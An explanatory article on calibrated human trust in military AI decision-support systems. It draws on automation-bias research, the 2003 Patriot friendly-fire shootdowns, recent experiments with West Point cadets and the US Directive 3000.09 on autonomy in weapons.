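# Calibrated trust in military AI decision support

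## What calibrated trust means

Researchers call an operator's trust in a system calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. An air-defence operator, for example, may have only seconds to accept or reject a computer's identification of an aircraft. Accepting a wrong "hostile" label could mean shooting down an airliner, and rejecting a correct one could let an attacker through. The operator rarely has time to identify the aircraft independently, so the decision depends heavily on how far they trust the computer.

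The idea of calibrated trust comes from research on pilots, ships' crews and factory operators. It has become urgent for armed forces because they now choose targets with the help of decision-support systems, which are software that gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions but leaves the decision to a person. It is disputed whether the people who approved these systems' proposals in Gaza and Iran really reviewed them.

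Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) studied the operator's problem experimentally in *What is Human in Judgment?*. Cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and a comparison group from the general public had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. Each participant then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their first answer. Some recommendations were wrong, so a participant could fail by following bad advice or by rejecting good advice. Much of the field's vocabulary serves to distinguish these two failures.

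### Trust, reliance and calibration

Later researchers still start from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by the engineers Lee and See. It treats trust as an attitude and reliance as an act. A person who trusts expects that someone or something will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose. Lee and See connect trust to reliance through a chain taken from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may therefore trust a system but not use it, because engaging it would take more time than is available.

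Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as a junior officer would if ordered to work from the software's list. They reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and argue that trust scores do not show whether people rely on the advice appropriately. To find that out, researchers have to check case by case whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and whether they act on the difference.

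Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and undertrust, which they call "distrust", is trust that falls short of them. One of their examples of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the automated navigation failed. As an example of undertrust, they cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The usual names for the resulting behaviour come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect or underuse of it "disuse". They wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse.

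For trust to match a system's reliability in the situation at hand, it must match the system's overall capability and also have two properties that Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is low if the system's performance swings from excellent to poor and the operator's trust hardly changes. Specificity has a functional side and a temporal side. An operator with high functional specificity might trust a system's measurement of speed and altitude while doubting its identification of the type of aircraft. With high temporal specificity, the same operator's trust would drop when an enemy began jamming the radar and recover when the jamming stopped.

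### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, or to miss what the machine does not flag. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A person commits an error of commission by following a wrong instruction or alert, as the crews of US Patriot missile batteries did when they fired on friendly aircraft in 2003. An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine gave no alert. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes an older definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues that covers both errors. In that definition, people use the machine's cue as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking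 and processing", meaning that they rely on it instead of checking carefully for themselves.

Omission errors are easy to overlook because nothing appears on the screen to question. A medical experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both omission and commission errors. Correct advice from the software cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect advice increased them by 86.6%. Participants whose software failed to raise an alert missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than participants who had no software, and most of the missed errors were serious. That difference is hard to explain unless having the software led people to do less of their own checking. Commission errors also occurred, but there were somewhat fewer of them.

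Algorithm aversion, a term from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. In the first of their five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers and forecast how well business-school applicants had gone on to do. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts for 15 applicants beside the true results, some saw their own forecasts scored the same way, some saw both and some saw neither. Each then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus. The model was more accurate than the people in all five studies, yet participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, including those who had seen it beat a human. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

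In their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues argue that automation bias and algorithm aversion are not two ends of one scale, so curing an operator of one need not push them towards the other. Someone who relies far too much on a system cannot also be averse to it, but someone who does not over-rely may or may not be averse. They also acknowledge that their experiment counts every rejection of correct AI advice as algorithm aversion, although a participant may simply have felt sure of their first answer and had no particular view of the machine.

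### Where software enters targeting

Armed forces divide up targeting in different ways. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses several published doctrines into four phases: setting the goals, developing a list of targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. For operators, the middle of this process consists of smaller steps, in which a person or a machine has to find an object, identify it, rank the options for attacking it, approve a strike and carry it out.

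Maven Smart System, the US military's flagship AI platform, uses software in nearly all of these steps. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the sequence. Computer-vision models search live satellite and drone video and put a labelled yellow box around each potential target. Human analysts review and validate the labels. An algorithm then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could make the strike, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike in the same interface and watches the effects through the sensor feeds. Defense One (2026) sums up Maven's core functions as generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage, a list that excludes approval, which stays with a person.

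The approver, however, sees what the earlier steps have left on the screen. A wrongly labeled object that passes validation appears in a ranked list with a weapon already proposed for it, and approving it would be an error of commission. If the models failed to detect a family in the next building, the approver would have to notice them without a box marking them on the screen.

An autonomous weapon has no such approver, because once activated it selects targets and applies force without further human action. Some classifications include landmines, so it need not contain any AI. Blanchard and Bruun place it in the execution phase alone, whereas decision support can describe, predict or recommend in several phases. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can kill at once, but one by a decision-support system harms nobody until a person acts on it. In US policy, the legal distinction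 between the two depends on whether an operator has selected the target.

A "human in the loop" is a person who must approve each action before it happens. This protects people only if the approver would sometimes refuse. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias can make the approver passive, in which case little more than a keystroke separates decision support from an autonomous weapon. Dorsey and Bo (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that lawyers and diplomats have nonetheless spent most of their effort on autonomous weapons.

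Calibration suits some steps of targeting better than others. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that the concept presupposes a known right answer and a fixed question. They imagine a hiker in fog who asks a tool which of two paths is shorter. The tool answers correctly, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker is caught in a storm, slips and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the answer but had asked the wrong question. Something similar can happen in targeting. Investigators can usually establish whether an aircraft was an airliner. But there is no known right answer to whether the military value of a strike justifies the civilian deaths it will probably cause, so nobody can state how accurately a system judges that. An operator with perfectly calibrated trust in the identification would still have to make that decision.

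### A thousand tracks

Even for identification, where right answers exist, a single accuracy figure is a poor guide. A hypothetical system classifies 1,000 tracks, each a record of one object's movement built up from sensor data. Of these, 950 are ordinary, and the system gets 98% of them right. The other 50 are unusual, perhaps because an aircraft has a faulty transponder or is flying an odd route, and the system gets 60% of those right. It makes 19 errors on the ordinary tracks and 20 on the unusual ones, so its overall accuracy is 96.1%.

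If an operator has read that figure and trusts every label at about 96%, their trust matches the system's average accuracy. On ordinary tracks they trust the system slightly too little, which does little harm. On unusual tracks they treat the label as almost certain, though it is wrong two times in five. In Lee and See's terms, the operator's trust has excellent overall calibration but no resolution.

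Now suppose the operator has time to check 50 tracks, and that a check always reveals the truth. A limit like this is realistic. CSIS cites exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a US Army targeting cell of roughly 20 people, using Maven, matched the performance of an Iraq War cell with more than 2,000. If the operator picks tracks at random, the 50 checks will on average include only two or three unusual tracks and find about two errors (50 × 0.039 = 1.95). If the operator checks only unusual tracks, the 50 checks will find 20 errors.

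| Where the 50 checks go | Errors found, on average | Errors left | Accuracy after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tracks only | 1 | 38 | 96.2% |
| Random | about 2 | about 37 | 96.3% |
| Half ordinary, half unusual | 10.5 | 28.5 | 97.2% |
| Unusual tracks only | 20 | 19 | 98.1% |

If a share *u* of the checks falls on unusual tracks, the operator finds 1 + 19*u* errors on average. With random checking, the operator would need about 513 checks to find 20 errors, more than half of all the tracks.

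Statistics on how often operators agree with the machine can hide the problem. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industrial tasks, lists several signs of excessive reliance, including accepting advice more often than the system is accurate and accepting wrong suggestions more often than right ones. An operator who rejected 39 of the 1,000 labels at random would show neither sign. The acceptance rate would be 96.1%, the same as the system's accuracy, and on average it would not differ between right and wrong labels. But 37 or 38 of the 39 wrong labels would still go through.

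The average also depends on the mix of cases. If the next 1,000 tracks include 300 unusual ones, the same software makes 134 errors and its accuracy falls to 86.6%. Accuracy in peacetime testing may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy in war, when pilots deliberately fly odd routes and equipment breaks.

An average accuracy figure cannot calibrate an operator's trust. Operators need to know how the system performs on different kinds of case, and they must be able to recognise which kind they are facing in the seconds they have. The software may not warn them that a case is unusual. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how a usually reliable medical model can receive an input unlike its training data and produce a confident wrong prediction, which a busy clinician does not question. An air-defence operator in that position would need some other sign that a track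 was unusual, such as a civilian flight schedule or a conflicting reading from a second sensor. Looking for such a sign takes attention, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found that people grow complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention.

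## How overtrust arises: air defence and experiments

### Two shootdowns in 2003

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that had just begun its descent towards an air base in Kuwait, instantly killing the pilot and navigator. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the object an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code, but received no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

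The symbol was wrong because the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to include a descending Tornado. They were based on the many types of missile available worldwide, although the threat from Iraq was much narrower. The aircraft did not answer the query because its IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

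The crew's one working check had therefore received no reply, as would also have happened with a missile. Their only remaining option was to wait. The British inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but by waiting, the crew would have risked their lives on the symbol being wrong. They had been trained to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators concluded the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement.

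Commanders then wanted a second look before any further launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, apparently because of electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only that the batteries prepare to fire. But they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, 30, was on a bombing run near Karbala, according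 to CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*.

A person was in the loop before the missile was launched at the false track, but did not realise that the order amounted to approval. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation hindsight, since the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

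Patriot's record against real missiles gave crews good reason to trust it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, and Patriot wrongly engaged two aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties. But because there were only nine real missiles, those two made up 18% of the 11 engagements. The share of "missile" labels that were false may have been higher still, because some false labels may not have led to a launch. The Tornado's lack of an IFF response was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the encrypted IFF system performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises.

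### Boredom and drill

Hawley traces the crews' overtrust to the 1970s. Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few other objects it could hit by mistake. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. Early studies, in which Hawley took part, found its software too "brittle" for that job, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode.

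In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. The Army was convinced afterwards that this worked, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley warned about the risks in a 1992 paper, but the Army then cut its crews' training and experience. The remaining training consisted largely of rote drills designed to certify soldiers for duty. The British inquiry found that the crew that fired on the Tornado had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

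Better drills would not solve the problem of attention. After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that nobody can reasonably expect such vigilance. People watch poorly when nothing happens, and a long run of correct results makes them complacent. Making a system more reliable can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in the West Point study by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

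Hawley takes undertrust seriously too. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. An incoming ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get it, so in his view the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, which he attributes to luck. He also warns that a mass missile attack could overwhelm operators who insist on controlling every step. He wants crews to build trust gradually by practising on difficult cases until they know when the system needs checking. By 2017 the Army was teaching operators to question Patriot's classifications, but it had not lengthened their training much, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests that departed from the script.

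Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) traces such accidents back to how armed forces buy and develop software. Ding's example is another Patriot failure. In 1991, the system did not intercept a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Army investigators blamed a software timing error that made tracking less precise the longer the system ran. A more vigilant crew probably would not have noticed the error in time.

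### The Army and the Navy

CSET's 2024 report on automation bias examines causes at three levels: the user's knowledge and confidence, the technical design, and the organisation's training and rules. To illustrate the user level, it uses Tesla's Autopilot. In the system's first fatal US crash, in 2016, the driver was watching a film and had ignored repeated alerts. At the design level, it compares Boeing, which lets pilots override the aircraft's limits, with Airbus, which does not, and finds that both approaches can be safe but have also led to fatal accidents.

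At the organisational level, Kahn and colleagues at CSET compare Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's shipborne air-defence system. With both systems, the crew can identify threats themselves, the system can identify threats and wait for a person to fire, or the system can fire unless a person intervenes. Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. The Navy's training material also warned them that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be malfunctioning. Kahn and colleagues infer that organisations can bias their crews for or against relying on automation, even when their systems are very similar.

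Patriot's history gives this explanation some support, because the Army's attitude to the automatic mode changed far more between 1984 and 2003 than the mode itself. But Patriot and Aegis crews also worked in different circumstances, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the organisation. Patriot's task in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system, but thought the design poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. It also described a Patriot battery as "very much alone", with weak links to other units. An Aegis ship has a larger team in its combat information centre, and no one has put a Navy crew in the position of the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado.

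The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote is also mixed evidence. It dates from 1991, so it cannot show how the Navy trained sailors before then. It tells sailors to send as many air units as possible to a contact that does not answer IFF, but adds that if time is short "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor following that rule might well have fired on the Tornado.

Aegis had been involved in a worse disaster in 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. If that account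 is right, relying more on Aegis would have saved the passengers. In December 2024, a month after CSET published its comparison, another Aegis cruiser shot down a US Navy fighter. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some of them systemic.

Kahn and colleagues recommend that organisations set qualification standards for users, who may need retesting as systems change, and regularly review their policies against what the technology can do. They also recommend that designers keep to a consistent philosophy and explain any departure from it to existing users. These measures might have helped the tactical director, who needed to know what "ready" would do in automatic mode. They would have helped less in the Tornado case, where the attackers lacked codes and communications. The official inquiries concentrated on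 such gaps. The British wanted every aircraft's IFF checked after take-off, and the Defense Science Board wanted protected corridors for returning aircraft. Kahn and colleagues explicitly exclude time pressure, workload and stress from their study, although these were major factors in both the Tornado and *Vincennes* shootdowns.

### When a person can be a fail-safe

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, draws a similar contrast between the services in *Army of None* (2018). In his account, Aegis crews set rules in advance for what the system may engage, so the automation carries out decisions they have already thought through, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 had handed their judgement over to the machine. He thinks the number of buttons a person must press matters less than whether that person understands what the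 system will do.

Scharre distinguishes three roles people play in using a weapon. As operators, they make it work, for example by finding a target that its sensors cannot find alone. As moral agents, they judge whether using force is right. As fail-safes, they step in when the weapon malfunctions or the situation has changed. Better software may take over much of the operator's work without making the other two roles unnecessary.

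Scharre's best-known example of a human fail-safe is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel on duty at a missile-warning centre in 1983. The satellite system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Scharre, says protocol required Petrov to report the attack, which would almost certainly have led to retaliation. Petrov had a "funny feeling" about the warning and reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, so he correctly treated it as a false alarm. Scharre argues that a machine in his place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do, without understanding what was at stake.

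People remember Petrov because he was right. The crew of the *Vincennes* also set aside what their system showed, and they were wrong. A sound override and a fatal one may feel much the same to the operator, so the freedom to overrule a machine is not enough to make someone a fail-safe. Petrov had a reason for doubt independent of the satellites because he knew roughly what an American first strike should look like. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable evidence. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case had the authority to stop the launch but had lost track of the system's mode, and the *Vincennes* crew had the right information but misread it under stress.

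Operators may have too little time to check what a system tells them. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Scharre compares future combat to stock trading, where algorithms act within milliseconds and people cannot intervene before a crash. At that speed, a person can act as a fail-safe only by limiting in advance where, when and against what the system may fire. Even a minute may be too short if the operator has nobody to call. A crew that believes a missile is heading for it also has a strong reason to fire first and check later, however well it understands the software, because hesitating could be fatal.

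### Friend or foe in ten seconds

Accident reports are a biased sample because they describe crews who trusted a false label and killed someone, while a crew that doubted a false label in time may leave no record. In experiments, researchers can count every answer, including those that would have done no harm.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest military experiment on overtrust, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, the aircraft-identification task that the West Point study later reused. Each person had five practice rounds with feedback and then identified ten aircraft. Some participants read that their adviser, an AI or a human, had undergone extensive testing and training, while others read that the testing and training were still under way.

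People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The figure was 25% for people who knew somewhat more and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. Participants' confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers over 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

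However, the curve measures reliance, and changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is also based on few participants, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. A closer measure of calibration is the share of changes that corrected an error rather than introduced one. Among people who had done badly in practice, this share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

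In 2026 Kahn and colleagues published a comparison of 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of that earlier public sample, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. They say behavioural research on automation bias in military settings is limited, and present their study as the first direct experimental evidence from a military population. The measures of bias and aversion below come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves.

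| | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the matched public sample. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, attitudes to AI, AI background, age and sex. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser was well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public sample. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may be responsible but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Cadets may have tried harder, and fewer than half of those invited completed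 the survey. AI background had no significant effect on who followed wrong advice, which does not fit the earlier curve well.

The counts in the study by Kahn and colleagues cast doubt on its apparent finding of undertrust, that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues write that they included only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which gives 519. The study counts 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, read that the AI agreed and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected good advice. Real aversion could be far below 44%. The admissions-forecasting experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues are firmer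 evidence of undertrust because the model was the better forecaster, though the participants were not soldiers.

The design also limits what either survey can show about calibration. The advice was right in only half of the conditions, whatever participants read about its testing. It was therefore no better than chance at telling friend from foe, and ignoring it would not have made participants less accurate on average. The surveys can show whether people respond to a claim of reliability, but not whether they learn how reliable a system is over weeks of using it.

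Combat differs from the survey in other ways. Survey participants risked nobody's life, had no commander or crew, and finished in minutes (the median cadet took 12). They could not commit errors of omission, because every chance to revise an answer came with advice. They also had to identify each aircraft themselves before seeing the recommendation, whereas the Patriot crew saw the machine's label first. A test closer to combat would show operators the label from the start and give them weeks of correct labels before a wrong one.

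## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Directive 3000.09 is the main US rule on how far the military may leave the use of force to machines. Scharre's team drafted it, and the Pentagon issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop.

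The directive's glossary counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. This includes weapons whose supervisor can stop an attack but does not have to approve it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still identify potential targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot, provided the operator keeps control over target selection. The operator may select a single object or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of one model.

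The Pentagon may therefore field a weapon that kills without anyone having approved the individual target. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. Some supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt, including those that defend bases and crewed ships against very fast or massed attacks. Patriot and Aegis appear to fit that exemption when they intercept missiles, even though Patriot's automatic mode contributed to the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown.

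The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy, now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any waiver (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026).

### Judgment and control

US officials deliberately left the meaning of "appropriate" open. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations said that the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates, as Noah Tan recounts in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Tan adds other factors, such as the time available and how the weapon might fail. A crew defending a warship against missiles may have seconds to act and no civilians nearby, while a crew attacking a vehicle in a town may have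 an hour and many civilians to consider. A single rule on how closely people must be involved would either slow the warship's crew too much or require too little human judgment in the town.

Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, reads the directive as requiring "broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where, and why" the military uses a weapon, but not manual control of it. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously.

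"Meaningful human control", a rival phrase common in international debates, seems to demand more. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, can find and destroy enemy radars by itself. A commander who knows that every radar in an area belongs to enemy air defences, and sends a Harpy there, has exercised judgment about the attack. The commander may not have meaningful control if that means being able to stop each strike, but may have it if limits on time and area are enough. Tan considers "meaningful human control" as ambiguous as the American phrase. The practical difference may also be small, because the directive requires weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else break it off or get further input from an operator. In Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments gave experts two years to draft international rules on autonomous weapons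 without deciding whether they would be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*.

The Pentagon itself has described the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed defence official cites it as support for the claim that an operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such statement, and if a person had to approve every target, there would be no autonomous weapons for the senior review to consider. The official may have meant current practice. Tan knows of no reports that the United States has deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, although the Pentagon has not directly ruled it out.

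### Interfaces, tests and training

Several of the directive's requirements would help operators calibrate their trust. The interface must be easy for a trained operator to understand, for example by showing which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. Such a display might have warned the Patriot tactical director in 2003 that launchers at "ready" would fire automatically.

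The interface must also give feedback on the system's status, but that need not include how certain the system is about a particular target. An operator might see that everything is working and still not know that the track on the screen is an unusual kind that the software often gets wrong. Another clause requires technology and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but this is little help to an operator with ten seconds to decide.

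The Department of Defense requires tests in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. After fielding a system, the services must watch for changes in it or its surroundings that call for new tests. This monitoring could reveal a drop in accuracy like the one in the thousand-track example, when unusual tracks became more common. However, the directive itself sets no minimum accuracy and does not require testers to report errors separately for each kind of case, although an operator would need that breakdown.

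The services must certify that operators are trained in what the system can do. They must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the system's limitations, including those an enemy might exploit. The Patriot crews of 2003 would not have met this standard. But a written requirement does not guarantee good training. When Hawley wrote in 2017, five years after the directive was first issued, the Army had still not lengthened Patriot training much.

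The directive also accounts for the harm undertrust can cause. It requires weapons to minimise failures that could lead to unintended attacks, but the glossary says this does not mean "never engaging targets". A Patriot battery that never fired would avoid shooting down friendly aircraft, but it would also fail to stop any missiles.

None of these provisions explicitly requires anyone to measure how often operators catch the system's mistakes. The closest requirement is in the senior review, where reviewers must verify before fielding that the interface, doctrine and training have been "demonstrated to allow" operators to exercise appropriate judgment. Testers could demonstrate this by inserting false targets into an exercise and counting how many the operators reject. But semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review.

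### When approval counts as selection

This matters most for software that proposes targets for a person to approve. The argument that such software can slip past the senior review has four premises. The first three come from the directive's text and the last is an interpretation of it:

1. A weapon intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected is semi-autonomous.
2. Weapons with only semi-autonomous modes do not need the senior review.
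3. Systems that are not weapon systems fall outside the directive.
4. An operator who approves a proposed target has selected it.

A drone that uses an image-recognition model to find and attack military trucks on its own would normally need the senior review twice. Suppose the same model instead runs on a server and proposes trucks to a sergeant, who approves one every ten seconds for a missile to hit. The missile is exempt from the review because it is semi-autonomous, and the software may not count as a weapon system at all. The sergeant's approval removes the need for the review, no matter how little the sergeant checks each truck.

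One could challenge the fourth premise by arguing that the software selected the target when it picked the truck out of the video, since the glossary defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement. But under the same glossary, a semi-autonomous weapon may identify potential targets and cue them to the operator, so the selection is evidently the operator's decision. A lawyer might reply that a sergeant with ten seconds and no other information does not really control that decision. The directive sets no minimum time or standard of checking that would settle the argument.

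The third premise depends on what counts as a weapon system, and the directive refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms for a definition. Software built into a missile launcher presumably counts. A platform like Maven, which handles intelligence and serves many different weapons, is a harder case. The directive has specific rules for testing AI inside weapons, so NOTUS goes too far in reporting that it does not cover the use and testing of AI. It is unclear whether the directive covers AI used earlier in the process, where a mistake can be just as deadly. Outdated data, for example, reportedly led US forces to strike a girls' school in Minab, Iran.

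The missile in the example would still be subject to other checks. The law of war binds anyone who authorises or carries out an attack, however the Pentagon classifies the equipment, and the directive also requires them to act with "appropriate care". The directive's human-judgment rule covers semi-autonomous weapons, as do its requirements on interfaces, testing and training, and the services must have lawyers review these weapons. A system that gave the sergeant no realistic chance to refuse would arguably break the human-judgment rule even though it was exempt from the senior review.

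These replies are strong where the software is part of a weapon, but they leave much of the checking to the service that wants to use the software. No senior officials from outside that service have to confirm that the sergeant can exercise judgment at that pace. Where the software is not part of a weapon system, the directive's testing and training duties do not apply, and the military has to rely on other rules. The 2026 NDAA, for instance, ordered a standard way of assessing the Pentagon's AI models, but Basumallik and colleagues note that the first assessments of major systems are not due until January 2028, and that a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year.

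The exemption also gives manufacturers a reason to keep a person in the chain, whether or not that person contributes much. Tan describes the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to engage. If the Pentagon classed such a drone as semi-autonomous, commanders could not later use it autonomously without the required approval. That is a safeguard as long as the operator checks the targets, but an operator who approved them all without checking would make the drone close to an autonomous weapon that had never gone through the review.

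### The contest over the rule in 2026

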